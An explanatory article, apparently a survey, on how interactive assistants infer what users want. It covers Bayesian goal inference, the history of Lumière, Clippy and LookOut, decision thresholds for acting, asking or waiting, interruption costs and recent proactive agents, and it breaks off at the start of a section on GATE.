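# How interactive assistants infer what a user wants: asking, learning from history, modelling utility and reading current work

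## What an assistant has to work out, and four sources of evidence

An interactive assistant is a program that does work for a person based on their requests and, in some designs, on what it can observe. Familiar examples include writing aids, coding tools and general chatbots. Most of them run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Before an assistant can help, it has to work out what the person wants. People rarely state this in full, and researchers have been looking for ways to infer the rest since well before chatbots.

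Suppose a writer with a draft open types "help me with this section". *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) uses this request as an example and notes that the leading chat models of the time replied by asking which section the user meant. Even if the assistant can see the section, the writer may want the text shorter, the argument stronger or the grammar fixed. Each goal calls for a different edit, and a wrong guess can make the draft worse. If a reviewer has just called the argument thin, for example, cutting 200 words will probably make it thinner.

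### Goal, preference, utility and objective

A goal is what a user is trying to achieve over anything from the next minute to several months. A writer has several nested goals at once, such as repairing a paragraph, finishing the section by Friday and getting the paper accepted. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems and sorts them partly by this difference in level. A "distal" intent is an end with the means left open ("get this past the reviewers"), while a "proximal" one is a concrete operation ("cut the second paragraph"). Shorter-term goals are probably easier to infer. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person's philosophy of writing is complex and hard to anticipate, but that their aim for the current phase of an introduction can be inferred from a short stretch of observed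 behaviour.

A preference is a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes or styles over others, such as short emails over long ones. Philosophers often use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y", and does not require it to last. The narrower sense is more useful for assistants because it separates a person's habits from what they want at the moment.

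Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for the user, which lets us compare and average outcomes. For example, a shorter draft might have a utility of 4 for the writer, a draft with corrected commas 5, and a draft with a better argument 9. Economists once thought such numbers measured pleasure. In the modern theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the numbers are derived from preferences and only represent them, on an interval scale. As with temperature, the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, and only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An edit with an even chance of having a utility of 9 or 1 has an expected utility of 5.

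The numbers are meaningful only if the user can rank the outcomes, and sometimes the user can't. A writer may never have compared a dry, exact opening with a vivid, looser one. Some of these rankings can be settled with a little reflection, others could be settled in more than one way, and some can never be settled because the person has no common measure for the things compared. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, in a context, so there is no fixed table of utilities to discover. They accept utility-like scores for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. Editing a section is arguably such a task, but running someone's whole working life is not.

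An objective is the system's written or numerical version of the user's goal, which it uses to guide and judge its output. Lam and colleagues give the example "Clarify the abstract's research contribution."

These four things can easily conflict. Our writer generally prefers short prose but wants more detail today, because a reviewer could not follow the method. The preference has not changed, but the goal conflicts with it, and for this section the longer draft has the higher utility. An assistant that knows only the preference may competently pursue the wrong objective, "tighten the section". How firmly the writer wants something also matters. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, Ram and colleagues distinguish a desire, which a person still weighs against other desires ("It would be nice if this were shorter"), from an intention, which settles what they will do ("I am cutting this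 to 800 words"). Almost none of the systems in their review treat the two differently.

### Why requests leave so much out

An underspecified request leaves out details needed to carry it out as the user wishes. People omit details partly because stating everything takes effort and is mostly unnecessary between people. *Brain readiness and the nature of language* argues that a language without ambiguity would be extremely unwieldy, so speakers use broad expressions and rely on the listener's knowledge of the situation. In a simulation in *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization*, artificial speakers that could count on a shared context sent shorter and more ambiguous messages, with no drop in successful communication. Such brevity depends on the listener having the context. A colleague who has read the reviews knows what "help me with this section"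 means, but an assistant that sees only those words and the text does not.

People leave things out even when their task is to convey everything. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired participants had a complete instruction in front of them and were asked to reproduce it through a chat interface. They conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. Long instructions can also leave things out. In an example from *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), a developer's prompt for a trip-planning assistant may specify the task, the tone and how to handle ambiguity, but not whether the assistant should warn about the weather or remind travellers about visas.

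In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what users leave out of their queries. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a program that searches the literature and writes a report with citations, and picked out the cases where a researcher rephrased a query after seeing an answer. In 176 of these 203 cases, the final query contained information absent from the first. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a description of what the answer should look like. The sample of three people is small, and the study deliberately excluded queries that worked the first time, so the figures describe failed requests and give little indication of how common failure is.

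The same team removed details of these kinds from complete benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents. Answers to the stripped questions covered less of what the full question had asked for, especially when scope or terminology was missing, but their citations were no less accurate. The agents usually gave no sign of noticing a gap. When they did notice one, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. The user therefore risks getting a well-sourced answer to a somewhat different question, which is harder to spot than a false answer.

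Saving effort cannot be the whole explanation, because often the user could not supply the missing detail if asked. Ram and colleagues separate three conditions that look identical in the text of a request:

- The user has left a detail open and any reasonable choice will do, such as which of two synonyms to use.
- The user has an answer in mind and has not said it, such as a journal's word limit.
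- The user has no answer yet but is not indifferent either, and will accept some versions and reject others on seeing them.

Asking the writer directly works for the word limit but wastes their time on the synonyms, and it may get no useful reply if the writer has not yet formed a preference. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this last case with a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal, and it feels wrong, but the user cannot say what tone would be better. An emotional draft is too much, and a toned-down revision is too distant. It takes several more turns before the drafts help the user realise that the essay should be emotionally restrained and still personally revealing.

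Kim and colleagues model such a user as someone with latent preferences that a suitable draft reveals. They acknowledge that some people start with no preferences and form them entirely from what the assistant offers. In that case, the assistant is partly shaping the goal it is supposed to infer.

Goals also change during the work. In *Writing as Problem Solving*, Hayes and Flower (1980) listed the way writing may change the writer's own goals among the main features of composition. Programming with an assistant has a similar pattern. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 74,998 messages that developers had sent to coding assistants in 11,579 sessions. Only 5.9% were requests for something new, while 24.8% were adjustments to existing code and 7.2% were attempts to redirect an assistant whose output ran but didn't do what the developer wanted. Some developers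 had new requirements, and others were still trying to explain their original ones.

Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, came closer to measuring the drift. For four months, students building a web application had to choose an intention, such as generating code or debugging, before each conversation with a chatbot. Two of the researchers later read 135 of the conversations and judged the purpose of each message. Every message matched the stated intention in only 38.5% of them. About a quarter departed from it in the first message, and later departures usually began with the second, right after the chatbot's first answer. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because students could choose only one intention per conversation and had to start a new one to change it. Still, the timing fits the claim in *Beyond Oracle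 Communication* (2026) that an assistant's response can trigger a shift in the user's goal without the user announcing it.

An assistant that misses such shifts performs worse. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned fixed problems into conversations in which a simulated user reveals details gradually, revises some of them, and moves from one task to a related one. Each conversation ended on the original problem, so they could grade the model's response against the original answer. On school mathematics, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of the problems when it received them whole and 80.5% after six such changes. The final problem was no harder after the changes, but the model also had to keep track of which instructions still held.

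### Four sources of evidence

If the request does not settle the goal, the assistant needs other evidence, and it can come from four places.

**Answers to questions.** Elicitation means finding out what a user wants by giving them questions, examples or choices to respond to. The most common form is a clarifying question, which an assistant asks before acting when a request fits several goals, such as "Should I shorten this, or work on the argument?" The answer is direct and up to date. But answering takes effort, and users have limited patience and may not know what they want.

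**Interaction history** is the record of a user's earlier conversations, edits, choices and corrections. If a user has cut the assistant's last ten drafts by a third, the assistant can reasonably guess, without interrupting to ask, that they prefer brevity. History is better evidence of preferences than of today's goal, which may call for the opposite of the usual pattern. It also tends to be narrow, since, as Shaikh and colleagues point out, a chatbot's memory normally covers only the user's dealings with that chatbot, a small part of what they do on a computer.

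**A model of the user's utilities.** A user model is a system's stored representation of a user's goals, knowledge, habits and preferences. Some user models also assign utilities, which lets the assistant weigh options the user has never commented on, such as whether a fourth example is worth another hundred words. These utilities are usually inferred from the user's choices. In the standard formula, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out and criticise, the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of c). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β increases, they pick the best option more reliably. At β = 1, one extra unit of expected utility multiplies the odds of a choice by about 2.7. A writer who keeps choosing the shorter of two drafts therefore probably gets more utility from short ones. However, people make systematic errors, which this formula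 treats as random noise. Without some assumption about those errors, choices alone cannot rule out that a person consistently chooses what they like least.

**Current context** is what the assistant can observe of the user's work now, such as the open document, the screen and recent actions. One example is a reviewer's comment open beside the section being written. This evidence is up to date and requires no typing, but it can mislead, since the writer may have opened the comment only to dismiss it. Collecting it also means watching the user, which intrudes on their privacy.

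The four sources overlap. A utility model is more a way of storing and using evidence than a separate source of it, because its numbers must come from answers, history or observation of current work. A user's answers also become part of their history, and an edit the writer made a minute ago could count as either history or current work.

### Combining the evidence: Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard method for combining such evidence. The assistant takes each goal's probability before a new observation (the prior) and multiplies it by the probability of the observation if that were the user's goal (the likelihood). It then divides each product by the sum of the products for all the goals under consideration, which gives the goal's new probability (the posterior).

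The numbers in this example are invented. From the writer's past requests, the assistant starts with a prior of 0.5 for shortening, 0.3 for strengthening the argument and 0.2 for fixing the grammar. It then sees that the writer has a reviewer's comment about the argument open. A writer who wanted a stronger argument would very likely have that comment open, so the likelihood is 0.8. A writer who wanted cuts or corrected grammar might have it open by chance, so the likelihood is 0.1 for each.

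| Possible goal | Prior | Likelihood of the open comment | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the section | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Strengthen the argument | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Fix the grammar | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.31, and dividing each by that total gives the last column, which sums to just under 1 because of rounding. One observation has moved the argument from second place to a clear lead. The ratio between the likelihoods caused this shift. If the comment had been equally likely under all three goals, the posteriors would have equalled the priors, however striking the comment looked. The posteriors can then serve as priors for the next piece of evidence, such as the writer's answer to a question. That evidence must be new, so a co-author's message that only repeats the reviewer's complaint should not count at full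 strength.

This calculation can only identify goals that are on the list. Suppose the writer wants the section translated. That goal is not in the table, so its prior is effectively zero, and no amount of evidence will raise it. This was workable in older systems because their designers fixed in advance the plans a user might have. But people can ask a present-day assistant for nearly anything, and as Ram and colleagues observe, there is often no list to match a request against. One response gives up the exact calculation but still weighs guesses against new evidence. A language model writes its guesses about the user as ordinary sentences, each with a degree of confidence, and revises them as observations come in.

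Even with a sound posterior, the assistant still has to decide whether a probability of 0.77 is enough to start rewriting, or whether it should ask first or wait. That depends on how much trouble a wrong edit would cause the writer and how much an interruption would annoy them.

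## Lumière and LookOut: estimating goals and deciding whether to act, ask or wait

In the 1990s, Eric Horvitz and other Microsoft researchers built two systems that decided when to act, ask or wait, and designers still borrow from both. Lumière estimated what people using Excel were trying to do and whether they would welcome help. LookOut read a person's email and chose between opening the calendar, asking first and doing nothing. Lumière led to the Office Assistant, the animated paperclip usually known as Clippy, whose reputation has made many people doubt that software should guess what its users want.

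### Experts behind the screen

The Lumière project began in 1993. In *The Lumière Project*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) describe how they first tested whether human experts could work out how to help users by watching them work. They used a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine. Users with different levels of skill worked through a set of Excel tasks, believing that an experimental help system was tracking them and would occasionally guess how to help. In fact, experts in a separate, soundproofed room watched the user's screen and typed advice, which appeared on a second monitor beside the user. The experts had not been told what the tasks were.

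The experts could identify goals this way, but they found it hard. They were typically unsure what a user wanted and whether a given piece of help was worth offering. Sometimes they recognised a goal suddenly after a period of confusion.

Poor advice distracted users from their tasks. Although they knew the system was experimental, they read its advice carefully and often took it seriously. When the advice was wrong, they would often start trying out the features it mentioned. The expert mistook this for confirmation of the guess and sent more advice of the same kind, so the user drifted further from the task.

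The experts were counting an effect of their own advice as new evidence of the user's goal. A user who has just read advice about charts is likely to open the chart menu whatever their goal is, so by Bayes' rule that action should barely change the probabilities. Any assistant that learns from reactions to its own suggestions can make the same mistake. With practice, the experts offered advice less often, broke it into small steps and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."), which made a wrong guess easier to ignore. Horvitz and colleagues report these observations without a count of how often the experts were right.

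The study also showed which clues the experts relied on. The team grouped them into six classes:

- **Search:** opening several menus in a row, scrolling through text, or clicking on things that do nothing.
- **Focus of attention:** selecting an object, or lingering on one part of a document after scrolling.
- **Introspection:** a sudden pause after a period of activity, or a marked slowdown.
- **Undesired effects:** undoing an action, or closing a dialog box soon after opening it without using it.
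- **Inefficient command sequences:** doing something the long way when a shortcut exists.
- **Content:** features of the document that are specific to the task.

The first versions of Lumière mostly left out the last class because using it required detailed knowledge of what spreadsheets mean. Several of the other classes show that a user is having difficulty, but not what the difficulty is. A pause, for example, could occur with almost any goal.

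### From clicks to probabilities

To detect when a user was searching or hesitating, the Lumière team needed a special version of Excel, which the Excel developers helped build, that reported mouse and keyboard actions, opened menus and selected objects. The team then wrote a small language for turning these events into observations about the user's behavior. Its building blocks included "no action for at least t seconds" and "these events in this order within t seconds", from which the team could define patterns such as "menu surfing". The language could also scale time periods to each user's working speed, so that a slow typist would not seem to be pausing constantly.

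The observations fed a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows between variables mark direct influences and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. In one small network from the paper, the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect whether the user needs help. A user who needs help is more likely to pause and to have recently searched through several menus. Distraction also makes a pause more likely, so the network includes it as another possible cause.

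Some invented numbers show how the clues combine. Suppose a user would welcome help 10% of the time. A pause occurs in 60% of those moments and 20% of the others, while a menu search occurs in 40% and 5%. A pause alone raises the probability that the user wants help from 10% to 25%, and a pause and a menu search together raise it to about 73%. Neither clue helps much in deciding what kind of help to give, so Lumière calculated both how likely the user was to want help now and how likely each possible problem was.

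The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems. If the user typed a question, a separate method searched it for about 600 known terms and estimated which problems they indicated. The system multiplied these probabilities, with weights, by those inferred from the user's recent actions, so that it could use those actions to interpret a vague question.

Goals change, so old actions should count for less. For some observations, experts set a horizon, a period or number of actions during which the evidence kept its full strength. After that, its likelihood under each goal moved gradually towards the value it would have had if the action had never happened. The experts could choose a half-life for this decay. With a half-life of ten actions, half of the remaining difference would disappear with every ten further actions. This is a simplification, as a fuller model would track how one goal leads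 to another, but that would need much more computation.

Users could adjust a "volume control", as the paper calls it, to set the probability above which Lumière offered help without a request. In one example, a small window of suggestions appeared after the user searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. If the user ignored it, the window showed a brief apology and disappeared, and the system did not offer help again until its leading guesses changed. Lumière also kept a lasting profile of the tasks each user had completed and the help topics they had read, and could use this to update its estimate of their needs. For problems that did not justify an interruption, it could recommend reading at the end of the session.

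These are sensible designs, and Horvitz and colleagues show that a program could make such estimates while someone worked. But they report no measurement of how often the prototype guessed correctly or whether it saved anyone time.

### What reached Office 97

Microsoft released the Office Assistant in January 1997 as part of Office 97. It covered far more ground than the prototype, with up to thousands of goals in each application, and it used detailed information about the current document and view. However, according to Horvitz and colleagues, it left out much of what had made the prototype cautious:

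- It kept no lasting profile of the user.
- It did not reason about competence.
- It looked at a small set of simple actions, and only the most recent ones, where Lumière had used rich sequences of events.
- When a user typed a question, it ignored the context and the user's recent actions.
- It did not use the probability that a user needed help, or the expected utility of helping, to decide when to offer it. The results of the inference appeared only when the user asked.

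*More about learning from the past*, a Microsoft blog post by Steven Sinofsky, who led the Office 97 design team, gives an example of what remained. If a user clicked Print, canceled, clicked Print again and then clicked on the Assistant, it would suggest help with printing.

The Assistant did interrupt people, but by cruder means. Horvitz told Salon in *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997) that its periodic tips were essentially random. The most notorious interruption followed a fixed pattern. When someone opened a new Word document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant said they seemed to be writing a letter and offered help. In a later memoir, _042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown_, Sinofsky calls this "really the mistake". Accepting the offer made things worse, because it opened a complicated series of forms with options most people never used.

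### Why people disliked it, and what that proves

Luke Swartz, then a student at Stanford, interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different on-screen characters for a thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*. *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, in The Harvard Crimson, reports that Swartz also identified the Assistant's unprompted offer to help write letters as its main fault. One student told the newspaper that they had "learned how to write letters in grade two".

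Repetition was another problem. *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a note from SIGCIS, a society for historians of computing, reports that experienced users found the Assistant condescending and that newcomers tired of seeing the same suggestion repeatedly. It cites the Microsoft engineer Chris Pratley's remark that the design favoured first-time use. A program with no lasting memory of its user would naturally repeat itself. The focus on first-time use may also explain why, as Sinofsky recalls, people often praised the Assistant in early tests, since a laboratory session is usually a first encounter.

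Users quoted by Salon called the character itself "cutesy", "obnoxious" and "rude", and one pointed out that people who open the help are already irritated. Swartz found that a character's appearance, manners and label could change how people responded to it. Swartz concluded that both the execution and the concept were at fault, although some users found the Assistant helpful or entertaining. This evidence doesn't show how widespread the dislike was. Newsgroup complaints come from people annoyed enough to write, and Microsoft was selling the product when Sinofsky told Salon that feedback was overwhelmingly positive. But Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in 2001, according to Fortune (2016).

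The letter offer failed even though its guess about the goal was often right, since someone who types "Dear" and a name probably is writing a letter. The mistake was assuming that the person needed help, so the failure is poor evidence that inferring goals does not work, though people sometimes take it that way. Horvitz and colleagues had already distinguished a goal, which is the task a user is focused on, from a need, which is information or an automated action that would make the task quicker or easier. A fluent letter writer has the goal of writing a letter but very little need for help.

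The parts Microsoft left out probably don't explain all of the Assistant's failure. Sinofsky writes that a Microsoft researcher later told The Economist the problem was that Office had not used enough of the Bayesian technology. This hurt Sinofsky, because the researchers had shared in the work. He argues that the inference itself was inadequate at the time, because Office had too many commands and users had too many decisions to make at any moment. Both men had a stake in the answer. Since Microsoft never released the full Lumière design to the public, nobody knows whether its profile and threshold would have saved the Assistant.

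In a 2003 experiment, *Be Quiet?*, Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko tested whether people object to all unrequested suggestions or only to bad ones. They gave 49 students an unfamiliar text editor controlled entirely by key combinations and asked them to make 25 changes to a document. One group had a printed manual, another had an on-screen assistant that answered spoken questions, and a third had the same assistant, but it also made suggestions. A hidden experimenter chose the assistant's words under strict rules. The assistant could point out a quicker method or give the command for an obvious next step, such as pasting after copying, but it could suggest each command only once, and never one that the participant had already used or asked about.

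Of the 15 people who received suggestions, 12 reacted favourably. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), they gave an average of 1.7 to the statement that suggestions came at the right time and 6.7 to the statement that the assistant was intrusive. All participants knew Clippy, and their impressions of it were decidedly negative. Of the 18 whose assistant only answered questions, just four liked the idea of adding suggestions. Bad experience with Clippy seems to have made people wary of a feature they might well have liked.

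The suggestions did not measurably improve performance. Average completion times were 874 seconds with suggestions, 869 with answers only and 805 with the manual, but neither these differences nor those in how many commands people remembered were statistically significant. The task was simple, the session was short, and a person was doing the inference, so the experiment shows that people can welcome competent suggestions but not that software could produce them. Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone (2004) varied the assistant's competence in a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance*, and found that its perceived usefulness depended on the types of error it made.

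Wendy Mackay advised developers to let users turn suggestions on and off instead of trying to make the suggestions more intelligent. In a study of hers cited by Xiao and colleagues, people learned a text editor's commands equally well whether or not the suggestions were relevant to what they were doing. A switch may be enough for a tool that teaches commands, but it helps less when an assistant's mistake changes the user's work. The decision whether to step in matters more in that case.

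### LookOut: acting or waiting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a system that made that decision for one narrow goal. When a user of Microsoft's email program Outlook opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. If it decided to help, it looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. If it could not identify a specific time, it might show the relevant week instead. This follows one of Horvitz's design principles, that when a system is unsure, doing less but doing it correctly is often more useful.

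The probability came from a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort messages into categories. Its first training set had about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut continued to learn by recording which messages led the user to open the calendar. The paper again gives no accuracy figures, and its main contribution is the rule for turning a probability into a decision.

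Horvitz begins with four outcomes. The user either has the goal or does not, and the system either acts or waits. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are:

- Acting: p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)
- Waiting: p × u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) × u(wait, no goal)

The system should choose whichever is higher. As p rises, acting becomes more attractive and waiting less so, and the two are equal at a threshold p*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives:

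p* = C ÷ (C + B)

Here C is the utility lost by unwanted action, u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal), and B is the utility gained by wanted action, u(act, goal) − u(wait, goal). If C equals B, the threshold is 0.5. If C is nine times B, the threshold is 0.9.

Suppose opening the calendar has a utility of 1.0 if the user wants it and 0.1 if not, while waiting has a utility of 0.4 if the user wants the calendar and 0.8 if not. (All numbers in this example are invented.) C is then 0.7 and B is 0.6, so LookOut should act when p is above 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.54.

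There is no single level of confidence at which an assistant should act. Xiao and colleagues recommended making suggestions only when confidence is extremely high, which is right if unwanted suggestions are very disruptive. In *AI as Design Material*, a 2026 university lecture, Mutlu applies Horvitz's rule to Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests the next few words of an email. Mutlu puts the threshold for these suggestions very low, because a user can ignore a wrong one by continuing to type. Shaikh and colleagues also used the rule in Gumbo, their 2025 assistant that watches the user's screen.

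### Adding the option to ask

LookOut could also ask the user whether they wanted an appointment. Asking is usually a milder mistake than acting when the user does not have the goal, but slower than acting when they do. Horvitz adds it as a third option with its own two utilities. Continuing the example:

| Option | User wants the calendar | User does not want it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
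| Act | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9p |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.25p |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.4p |

Waiting and asking have the same expected utility when 0.8 − 0.4p = 0.6 + 0.25p, which gives p ≈ 0.31. Asking and acting have the same expected utility when 0.6 + 0.25p = 0.1 + 0.9p, which gives p ≈ 0.77. LookOut should therefore wait when p is below 0.31, ask when it is between 0.31 and 0.77, and act when it is above 0.77. At p = 0.5, acting has an expected utility of 0.55, waiting 0.60 and asking 0.725.

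With these utilities, the assistant that put a probability of 0.77 on its writer wanting a stronger argument would be at the threshold between asking and rewriting. But an unwanted rewrite is probably harder to undo than an unwanted calendar. That would raise the upper threshold, so asking looks better.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation, and being busy can raise or lower them. Horvitz notes that unwanted action becomes more harmful as a user concentrates harder on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. But a user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to provide help they want, which lowers the threshold.

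| Situation | Changed utilities | Wait below | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | None | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Deep in another task | Unwanted action 0.0, unwanted question 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| In a hurry to schedule | Waiting when help is wanted 0.2, asking when it is wanted 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

When the user is concentrating, the threshold for asking rises but the threshold for acting stays the same. The threshold for acting depends on how much worse an unwanted action is than an unwanted question, and here both have become worse by 0.1. If only the unwanted action became worse, this threshold would rise to 0.80. A hurried user needs a system that steps in sooner and skips more of the questions, so the label "busy" alone does not show which way to adjust the thresholds.

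If questions are annoying enough, the middle range disappears. In the original example, if both utilities for asking were another 0.15 lower, asking would never be better than both alternatives, and the system would go back to the single threshold of 0.54.

LookOut came with default utilities. Users could replace these or set the two thresholds directly, which is easier than assigning numbers to six outcomes. A user who sets a threshold is still judging how good or bad the outcomes are, because the formula for p* uses their utilities.

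A correct guess can still come too early. Horvitz's team recorded how long several people spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves. The preferred delay grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, rising slowly for very short messages, faster for medium ones and then levelling off. In the one user's sample that Horvitz plots, the delays are all within about ten seconds. LookOut used a standard version of this curve and could also learn a user's own timing. Message length is a crude measure of how long someone needs, and the team was still investigating others, such as how ambiguous the dates in a message were.

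After asking a question, LookOut waited longer for a reply if it estimated that the user was likely to want the service. It also waited longer if its microphone picked up the user saying "hmmm". If no answer came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much learning a fact before deciding improves the expected outcome. In the scheduling example, suppose p = 0.5 and LookOut could find out for certain, with no loss of utility, whether the user wanted the calendar. It would act if they did (utility 1.0) and wait if they did not (utility 0.8), for an average of 0.9. Without the information, the best option apart from asking is to wait, which has an expected utility of 0.6, so the information is worth 0.3.

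The utilities for asking in the table are lower than these ideal results by 0.15 when the user wants the calendar and by 0.2 when they do not. One can read these gaps as the utility lost to delay and interruption. At p = 0.5 the average loss is 0.175, less than the 0.3 gained from certainty, so the question is worth asking. An answer is useful to the decision only if it could change what the assistant does. At p = 0.95, LookOut would act without asking and be wrong only 5% of the time, so certainty would add just 0.035, far less than the loss of about 0.15 from asking.

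The calculation assumes that the user knows the answer. Suppose instead that the user's reply is right only 80% of the time, perhaps because they have not yet decided whether to meet. After a "yes", the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the expected utility of acting is 0.82. After a "no", the probability falls to 0.2, and the expected utility of waiting is 0.72. The average is 0.77, so the question is now worth 0.17, slightly less than the utility lost by asking. Asking someone who has not made up their mind may be a mistake even when the assistant is very uncertain.

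The Lumière team had experimented early on with approximate calculations of this kind to identify which unobserved fact would be most valuable to learn next, either from the user or from information about the program that was hard to obtain. But the Excel prototype only monitored the user and accepted questions, without asking any. LookOut asked about a single goal, so it did not have to choose among many possible questions.

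### The cost of interrupting

Horvitz's rule needs an estimate of how much an interruption costs, and Microsoft researchers spent the following years trying to supply one. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* describes weighing the benefit of a message against the cost of interrupting its recipient, both measured in dollars. *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption* presents methods for learning that cost from computer activity, sound, images and online calendars. During a training period, the *BusyBody* system occasionally asked people how interruptible they felt. It then predicted the cost of interrupting them from signs such as their recent computer activity, their location, the time of day and whether a conversation was going on. This work replaced LookOut's fixed utilities with estimates for a particular person at a particular moment, but it required much closer monitoring.

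Tao An, in *When Should the Agent Speak?* (2026), surveys work on the timing of unprompted help and finds two groups of researchers who have hardly cited each other. Work on interruptions from 1999 to 2017 analysed the drawbacks of interrupting rigorously, but the assistants of the time could do little after interrupting. Work on proactive agents from 2024 to 2026 has capable assistants, but no paper combines the different drawbacks. Some papers penalise false alarms, for example, while others consider mental effort, social awkwardness or the computing required.

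The usual score for these agents, F1, ignores how much each interruption disrupts the user. It combines precision, the share of offers that were right, with recall, the share of suitable occasions on which the agent made an offer. *Proactive Agent* (2024) reports an F1 score of 66.47% for offering assistance. Suppose two assistants each face 100 occasions when the user wants help. One helps on 60 of them and interrupts needlessly 10 times. The other helps on 80 and interrupts needlessly 47 times. Both have an F1 of about 0.7, but someone trying to concentrate would probably prefer the first, and someone learning new software might prefer the second.

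Some recent agents apply a decision rule before the language model responds. *PRISM* (2026) separates deciding whether to step in from writing the response, so developers can adjust one without the other. On the ProactiveBench benchmark, it produced 22.78% fewer false alarms than strong earlier methods. But a benchmark's labels may not match what people want. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) points out that most of these tests recognise only one correct moment to step in, often in artificial conversations. It instead compares an agent's timing with the judgements of people who took part in the conversation.

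*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends LookOut's choice in two ways. First, the value of waiting includes the better decision the assistant may make a few seconds later if it learns more. LookOut's four outcomes leave this out. Second, permission is a separate condition. An assistant may be 99% sure that a user wants an email sent and still have no authority to send it. In this framework, the assistant can act only within permissions that the user has verifiably given, and accepting earlier suggestions does not count as giving permission.

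Studies of people at work support the emphasis on timing. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* examined 229 interventions by a coding assistant. Developers engaged with 52% of suggestions that came at natural breaks, such as just after saving a completed set of changes, and dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task. They took 45 seconds to interpret well-timed suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for replies they had requested. A randomised experiment, *Need Help?*, found significant benefits from adding a proactive chat assistant to a programming tool. Unrequested help from current models can therefore be useful, but Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026) still found important gaps in the capabilities of models that guide people through step-by-step tasks.

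Designers can also make interruptions less disruptive. *Jarvis* (2026) is a speech agent for group conversations that can raise a hand and wait for permission to speak. Participants scored it higher for not being intrusive when it raised a hand (4.70) than when it simply spoke (3.57). They always used the hand-raising version second, so some of the improvement may be due to familiarity. In the scheduling example, a gesture that raised the utility of an unwanted question from 0.6 to 0.75 would widen the range for asking from 0.31–0.77 to about 0.10–0.81.

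Assistants still cannot easily learn from results when to step in. Tao An compares proactive assistants with phone health apps, some of which randomly vary whether they send a prompt and then measure its effect on an agreed short-term outcome. General assistants have no such outcome, and acceptance rates are a poor substitute because users may accept suggestions that waste their time and dismiss ones that would have saved it. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) proposes giving users more direct control, including "interruption budgets" and explanations of why the assistant is speaking now.

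## GATE: asking users open questions about what they want

LookOut asked one question about one goal, and Horvitz knew beforehand what each answer would mean. A language model can write new questions for almost any task and interpret replies in the user's own words. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) uses this ability in a method called generative active task elicitation (GATE). The model questions someone about their preferences for a few minutes, then uses the transcript to predict what they would decide in new cases.

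GATE's running example is a person who says they like tennis articles. This could mean news of the professional circuit or advice on improving a serve, and a few sample articles might not show whether tennis satire counts. People writing a prompt often fail to foresee such cases, but an interviewer can bring them up.

### Weighing effort against accuracy

A good elicitation method takes little effort from the user and leads to predictions that match the user's decisions. Li and colleagues combine these aims in a quantity to be made as small as possible, on average across users:

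α × C(s) + β × A(f, f̂(s))

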